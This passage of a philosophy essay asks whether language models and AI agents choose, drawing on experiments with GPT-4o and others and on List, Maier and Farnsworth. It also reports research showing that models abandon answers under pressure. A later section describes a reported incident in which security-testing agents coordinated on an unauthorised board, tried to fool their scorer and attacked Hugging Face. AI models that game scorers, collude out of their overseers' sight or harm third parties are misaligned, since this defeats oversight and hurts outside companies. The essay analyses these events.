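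Wu also reports that models accepted the false account more often when their first preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as strong if it agreed with the human annotators and weak if it didn't, which only indirectly measures how strongly the model preferred one answer.

### Changing an answer under pressure

A model can abandon its choice even when correctly reminded of it. In a third condition, the experimenter correctly stated which answer the model had chosen, then said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. A programming error spoiled this condition for two of the models. The other thirteen gave in at a median rate of 91.4 per cent.

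Nobody misled the models about what they had chosen, so giving in isn't choice blindness. It may not be irrational either. If the woman's friend tells her that flat B is much better, she may reasonably wonder whether he knows something about the building. But he would normally have to say what it was, and the experimenter gave the models no argument. Wu cites research suggesting that training on human preferences can make models more likely to agree with users, which might explain why so many gave in.

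This makes the 99 per cent from the guessing game seem weaker evidence of commitment. Shkolnikov's models kept to a choice when someone neutrally asked what it was, and Wu's models mostly kept to theirs when someone described it wrongly. But when someone disagreed with the choice, most of Wu's models gave it up. The studies used different models, but together they suggest that having a choice in the text helps a model report it and does much less to make the model stand by it.

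### An essay that GPT-4o could "freely choose"

The students who wrote in favour of higher tuition fees became less opposed to them only if they believed they had freely chosen to write. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) similarly asked GPT-4o to write essays for or against Vladimir Putin.

The main experiment consisted of 900 separate conversations with GPT-4o. In some, the researchers ordered it to write a positive or a negative essay about Putin. In others, they told it that it could choose freely which kind to write, but that they already had more essays of one kind, so the other would be more useful. In a comparison group, it wrote about an unrelated subject. GPT-4o then rated Putin on four questions, after being told to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge.

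Lehr and colleagues measured changes in GPT-4o's rating of Putin in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings varied. Compared with essays on the unrelated subject, a positive essay raised the rating by 0.95 standard deviations when GPT-4o was ordered to write it and by 1.24 when the choice was supposedly free. A negative essay lowered the rating by 0.81 under orders and by 1.09 under supposedly free choice. The wording about choice therefore made the shift about a third larger in both directions.

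Better essays might have been more persuasive, so the team had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Adjusting for these ratings hardly changed the result.

The comparison with people is imperfect, because people told which essay to write usually change their views little or not at all, whereas GPT-4o shifted a great deal. Lehr and colleagues accept that this shift under instruction may come just from having a positive or negative essay in the conversation. They argue that the essay's presence wouldn't predict the extra shift after a free choice, and that the extra shift suggests something like a human sense of self. They add that it is still unclear how closely the process resembles the human one.

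Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) reject this argument in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They point out that everything a language model writes depends on the preceding text, which includes the words "freely choose". Any effect of those words is therefore an effect of context, just as the essay's effect is. In the preprint of their letter, they add that small and seemingly irrelevant features of a prompt can drastically change a model's answers. They also report that GPT-4o's ratings shifted with the content of an essay regardless of who had written it.

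In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, not that it is sentient. They also present new data that they say invalidate the criticism of their evidence.

The finding about authorship could explain why GPT-4o's ratings shifted even under orders, but by itself it doesn't explain why the wording about choice made the shift larger. Explaining the larger shift doesn't require a sense of self either. People who read a stranger's essay praising Putin will probably think the stranger likes him more if the essay was written freely than if it was written under orders. GPT-4o learned from text by people who draw such conclusions, and it may rate Putin as the writer of a freely chosen essay probably would. This would resemble the self-perception that Bem described in people.

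The instructions in both conditions also made clear which essay the researchers wanted, so the experiment varied what GPT-4o read about its choice more than the choice itself. To test the simpler explanation, researchers could show GPT-4o someone else's essay, say that the writer had either chosen the side freely or followed orders, and ask it to predict the writer's ratings of Putin. If its predictions showed the same extra shift, the original result would be little evidence that GPT-4o treated the essay as its own choice.

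## If human choice is partly narrative, do artificial systems choose?

The narrative view of human choice may seem to settle what we should think about machines. The inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human choice is only a narrative. People decide by a process that involves no choosing, and then tell a story in which they chose.
2. Artificial systems lack this narrative, or lack the experience behind it.
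3. Artificial systems therefore decide without anything like choice.

The first premise depends on the elimination claim. The report, feeling and social claims are too weak, because all three could be true of the woman even if she decided on flat A by comparing it with flat B.

Even the elimination claim doesn't lead to the conclusion, because the claim is only about people. If nobody had ever compared two options before acting, a chess program would still compare its moves, as anyone can check by reading its code. We would then have to say that chess programs choose and people don't. To reach the conclusion, anyone defending the inference has to explain how the narrative is related to choosing. The narrative might play no part in choosing, or it might be what choosing consists in.

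### A story that does nothing

Suppose a relocation company uses a program that scores flats with the woman's own weights for quiet and size, and it returns flat A without an explanation. If her story played no part in her decision, removing it would change nothing about how she arrived at flat A, so the program's lack of a story can't make its decision different from hers. In that case, either both of them chose or neither did, depending on whether comparing the flats counts as choosing.

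There may be many other differences between them. She might have pictured herself waking up in each bedroom, for example. But we would have to look at how each decision was made to find those differences, because we can't infer them from the lack of a story afterwards.

### A story that makes the choice

On the other reading, the woman's decision to take flat A counts as a choice because she can say why she took it, stand by her answer, and reconsider if her friend gives her a good reason to. Choice would then be real, but it would depend on her taking part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons.

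The second premise now looks doubtful for language models, which partly qualify as choosers by this standard. They give reasons fluently, and after training some can report fairly accurately how heavily they weight the features of a flat. They respond to reasons less well. Most of the models in Wu's experiment abandoned their answer when someone insisted, without any argument, that the other one was better.

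A defender of the inference could require more than this, such as the pressure from other people that McGeer thinks holds us to what we say about ourselves. A model that describes its preferences to one user may never interact with anyone who remembers what it said. But that is due to how people currently use models, and a program could store a model's statements and let later users challenge it with them.

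The defender could also require that the chooser have something at stake. Unlike the relocation program, the woman will lie awake if she picks the wrong flat. But having something at stake isn't part of a narrative, so anyone who requires it has adopted a different theory, in which choosing depends on having needs.

Treating narrative as essential to choice would also exclude animals. In *Artificial Intelligence and Free Will* (2023), John Maier gives the example of a dolphin that can reach the same place by several routes. Following Steward, he says it is up to the dolphin which one it takes. But a dolphin can't justify its route to anyone, so if choice required a narrative, the dolphin would never choose.

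### Four systems, one at a time

On the functional view, we have to examine each artificial system separately. List's three conditions for free will offer a way to do this. He says a system meets them if we have good explanatory reasons to describe it as an intentional agent that has alternatives to choose from and controls what it does. The table applies the conditions to four systems. The entries for the two language models go beyond what he says about particular models.

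| | Does it act on beliefs and goals? | Does it have alternatives to choose from? | Do its beliefs and goals make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Only in a manner of speaking | It has two outputs but considers neither | A description of the switch explains as much |
| Chess engine | It has a goal, of a very narrow kind | It works out where many moves would lead | A change in its scoring changes its move |
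| Language model answering once | Depends on the question | Depends on the question | Researchers can test this by changing its internal state |
| Language model acting with tools | Often seems to | Often writes several down | Researchers can also test this by changing its notes |

List denies that thermostats and chess computers have free will. We can explain everything a thermostat does without saying that it "believes" the room is too cold. He thinks the same is true of a chess computer, because we could explain its moves with a rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning options or goals.

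This is convincing for the thermostat but less so for the chess engine. Nobody could write out such a rule position by position, so we would state it as "make the move with the best score". List concedes in a footnote that if we need the scoring function to state the rule, we may not have eliminated choice. The engine meets the definition of choice used here, but it could still lack the richer capacities he associates with free will.

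The results also depend on how strict the test is. In late 2024, List asked whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as an agent with options. By March 2025 he asked only for good explanatory reasons to do so, an easier test to pass, but he still excluded the chess computer.

A language model that answers a single question is harder to classify. Critics have called such models "stochastic parrots" that merely produce statistically likely text, and a model that tells different users different things may have no stable beliefs. List cites a reply by Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs would help a model predict text, so it may have acquired some as a by-product of training. They regard this as largely an empirical question. In 2023, for example, Gurnee and Tegmark found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and dates.

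However, a belief about Prague's location is not a preference between options. The same model may also choose in one conversation and not in another. When GPT-4o picked flats on Macbeth's behalf, its picks followed the preferences it had acquired in training, which is good evidence that it was evaluating the flats. When Shkolnikov told Gemma to choose one of ten options secretly, it didn't settle on any of them, and a random draw later determined its answer, so the decision was made without a choice.

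The steering experiments bear on the third condition because they suggest that a model's internal state has some effect on its answer. But part of List's test requires the same state to lead to the same action in similar circumstances, and a model whose answer flips when someone rewords the question would fail that part.

A language model with tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, can take many steps towards one goal. It may write down several approaches, try one, read the result and switch to another. Working in steps makes the model easier to test. A researcher could edit its notes to say that the first approach has failed, and see whether it turns to the second. If it does, its record of its progress affected what it did.

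Sven Nyholm objects that machines like these act only when people set them going, so we should think of their agency as part of a collaboration that humans initiate and supervise. List answers that a system may have free will only while it is active, just as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. He thinks we could describe this drone as taking the initiative.

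List concludes that an AI system has free will in a practical sense if it is best explained as an agent that meets his conditions. He thinks this is less far-fetched than people might expect, though he doesn't name any existing system that has free will. The free will would belong to the whole system and not to the computer running it, just as a person's free will belongs to her and not to her brain. The philosopher Frank Martela goes further and finds that generative AI meets all three conditions, based on two agents built on language models that he examined, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. How far his finding extends to other agents depends on whether the plans they write guide what they do.

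### Maier's argument from appearances

Maier reached a similar conclusion before List, but he set a different standard. In his view, an agent has free will if it regularly faces several options and really chooses among them. This description has to be true, not just useful, because we could usefully describe a marionette the same way.

Maier thinks some AI systems probably do choose, because they appear to deliberate and he finds no good reason to distrust the appearance. His example is AlphaZero, a Google program that plays chess and Go. He accepts that a calculator has no options, because it is programmed to answer only "8" to "4 + 4". But AlphaZero's neural networks learned their patterns in training, and if a critic counts that as being programmed, people's brains may be programmed as well.

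Appearances alone can't show that a system chooses, because a stored table of moves could look the same. AlphaZero is a good candidate because it searches through possible continuations before it moves. Maier also points out that it may respond differently to the same opening on different occasions. That answers the objection that it can only ever do one thing, but a random element doesn't show that it compares anything.

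### Does choosing take a living body?

In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, the biologist Keith Farnsworth (2017) argues that present-day robots lack free will mainly because they don't make themselves. He requires an agent to be a "Kantian whole", a system whose parts each depend on the whole for their existence. His main example is a bacterial cell, in which molecules speed up the reactions that produce those same molecules. A Mars rover can drive itself, but people gathered its materials, put it together and gave it a goal, so he counts it as an extension of those people, like a very sophisticated hammer. The rover and its design team together would meet the requirement.

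Farnsworth requires self-construction partly to answer the philosopher Galen Strawson's argument that an agent with free will would have to be the cause of itself. Living things do at least build themselves, but Farnsworth accepts that an organism doesn't choose its most basic goal, which evolution shaped and its parents passed on. It isn't obvious why a goal inherited from parents should be more one's own than a goal set by engineers.

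Farnsworth's account of how an agent selects an action doesn't exclude machines. One part of the agent lists possible responses, another predicts their outcomes, and a third picks the outcome that best serves the agent's goal. He says an ordinary computer could in principle do all this. For what he calls deep free will, the agent must also have some control over what it wants, as when someone wants a whole bottle of whisky, thinks of the consequences and masters the desire. So even if he is right that a robot can't be free, it could still compare two options and take the better one.

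Mitchell's view of agency suggests a related objection, that a language model doesn't have to keep itself alive by what it writes. This is a good reason to doubt that any answer is better or worse for the model, but a weaker reason to deny that the model compares options, because a system can use a preference to compare two flats regardless of where the preference came from.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), which is sympathetic to Steward's view, emphasises an agent's history. It argues that what an agent can do depends on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, as well as on its make-up and surroundings. By this standard, a model that starts every conversation afresh has very little history of its own, and an agent that keeps notes on what it has tried has somewhat more.

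### Does choosing take experience?

Some critics think free will requires consciousness. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique of List, cites research by Shepherd in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. This may show that List's notion of free will differs from the ordinary one, but it can't show whether an unconscious robot compares its options.

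List and Maier treat free will and consciousness as separate, and Farnsworth also thinks free will doesn't seem to require consciousness. Maier imagines a person whose every movement and thought an outside controller directs. She would choose nothing, but she could still see yellow and feel pain. Conversely, he thinks a philosophical zombie, a hypothetical being that behaves just like a person but experiences nothing, could face a range of options and choose one. Dennett denied that zombies make sense, so not everyone will accept this example.

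Even the sensation of choosing may depend on something that machines could have. McCarthy thought it arises because people can introspect on the stage when they have identified their options. A program could also list its options and inspect the list, although this wouldn't show whether the program felt anything.

Requiring experience for choice is especially awkward for someone who accepts the feeling claim. If a decision becomes a choice because of an experience that does nothing to bring about the act, two systems could go through the same steps from the same causes and only one of them would have chosen. That position is consistent, but we would learn nothing about how machines decide from finding that they don't choose in this sense.

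### Does it depend on who is looking?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can say whether a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, which is a set of four commitments the observer makes. On their account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to pursue them. Whether a system meets each of these conditions depends on one of the four commitments.

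For example, we could count the random number generator an AI system uses as part of the system or as separate from it. This affects how we describe the game in which a model had to pick one of ten options. If the generator is part of the system, then the system selected option 3, but otherwise the model only supplied probabilities and something else made the selection.

Goals raise a similar problem. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and we could even say a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Abel and colleagues cite a standard result about inferring a system's goals from its behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero to a system, no action is worse than any other, so any behaviour is consistent with that goal. We therefore can't identify a system's goal from its behaviour alone, and need some further principle, such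 as preferring the simplest goal that fits.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. But a property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A train's speed is different when measured from the platform than from a passing car, and we can get either measurement wrong. Likewise, once we define a system's boundaries and what counts as comparing, we can test whether it compares, and the result won't depend on who is watching.

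Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They also do not say how to choose between frames. Some disagreements about AI may be about which frame to use, since AI researchers generally use much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans, as *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes.

### Explaining AI agents by their motives

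In 2026, investigators had to explain what a group of AI agents had done. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them took part in activity against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, after six days of work at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on the agents' behaviour for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

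Shivam explains the start of the incident in terms of beliefs and goals. Many agents believed their tasks were impossible, so they looked for other ways to get the "flag" they needed, or tried to make the automatic scorer accept an invalid solution.

Unlike a list of the agents' commands, this explains why they targeted the scorer instead of continuing with the exercise. It also implies that agents who thought their task was solvable would have cheated less, which OpenAI could test. If they did cheat less, their belief about the task would be making a difference in List's sense, and giving agents a way to report an impossible task might prevent some cheating.

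It is harder to be sure that the agents acted because of the belief. Part of the evidence is what they wrote in their chains of thought, which may leave out or misstate why they acted. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to analyze the data. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk describes this AI analysis as "very credulous", and the article says that the agents' reasoning often swayed it. The woman's friend would have much the same problem if he checked her story with someone who tended to believe whatever she said.

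Some of this behavior could also have more than one motive. Mother Jones describes an agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then was apparently persuaded to run an experiment that meant failing individually. Agents spoke of "sacrificing" themselves for the swarm. Loyalty to the group would explain this, but so would a tendency to follow instructions. The board was full of assignments, and Shivam reports that a single agent issued hundreds of them. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could give agents the same instruction from a source outside the group. If the agents were acting out of loyalty, they should be less willing to follow it.

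At least one agent refused to take part. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes the agent's reasoning from the report. The agent suspected that another agent had uploaded harmful datasets, and called this malicious. A good explanation would have to account for why this agent refused when hundreds of others joined in. For instance, it might have read different messages, or an early random draw might have changed how its reasoning developed.

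METR had already urged AI companies to investigate the "motives" behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Tracing a motive to training or deployment doesn't make it less real.

### Responsibility and moral status

Even if further tests confirmed that the agents had compared their options and chosen to attack Hugging Face, that alone wouldn't make them blameworthy. List thinks moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thinking as well as free will, and that animals can have free will without this capacity. The agent that called the datasets malicious may have been making a moral judgement or just using the usual technical term for harmful code.

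It also wouldn't follow that people were less responsible. Neuroscience News, in its summary of Martela's study, says that autonomy may shift moral accountability from developers to AI agents. But one party can gain responsibility without another losing it. If a restaurant owner employs a cook he knows never washes his hands, the owner is responsible when customers fall ill, even though the cook chose not to wash. Shivam reports that OpenAI ran its test with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do. People made that decision, and they are responsible for it whether or not the agents chose anything. How much they are to blame depends on other things, such as what they could have foreseen.

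Whether something chooses is a separate question from whether it has moral status, which means that it counts for its own sake and can be wronged. If moral status depends on being able to suffer or enjoy things, choosing isn't necessary for it, since the person in Maier's example chooses nothing but can be in pain. Choosing isn't sufficient either, since a chess engine chooses its moves but presumably feels nothing. Someone who thinks frustrating any agent's goals is bad for it would give choice more weight, but would have to explain why beating a chess engine doesn't wrong it.

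Whether a system explains itself accurately doesn't settle its moral status either. P.S. made up a reason for picking the shovel, but that didn't make his welfare matter less. Confabulation doesn't show that a model has no interests, and an agent's statement that it is sacrificing itself doesn't show that it had anything to lose.
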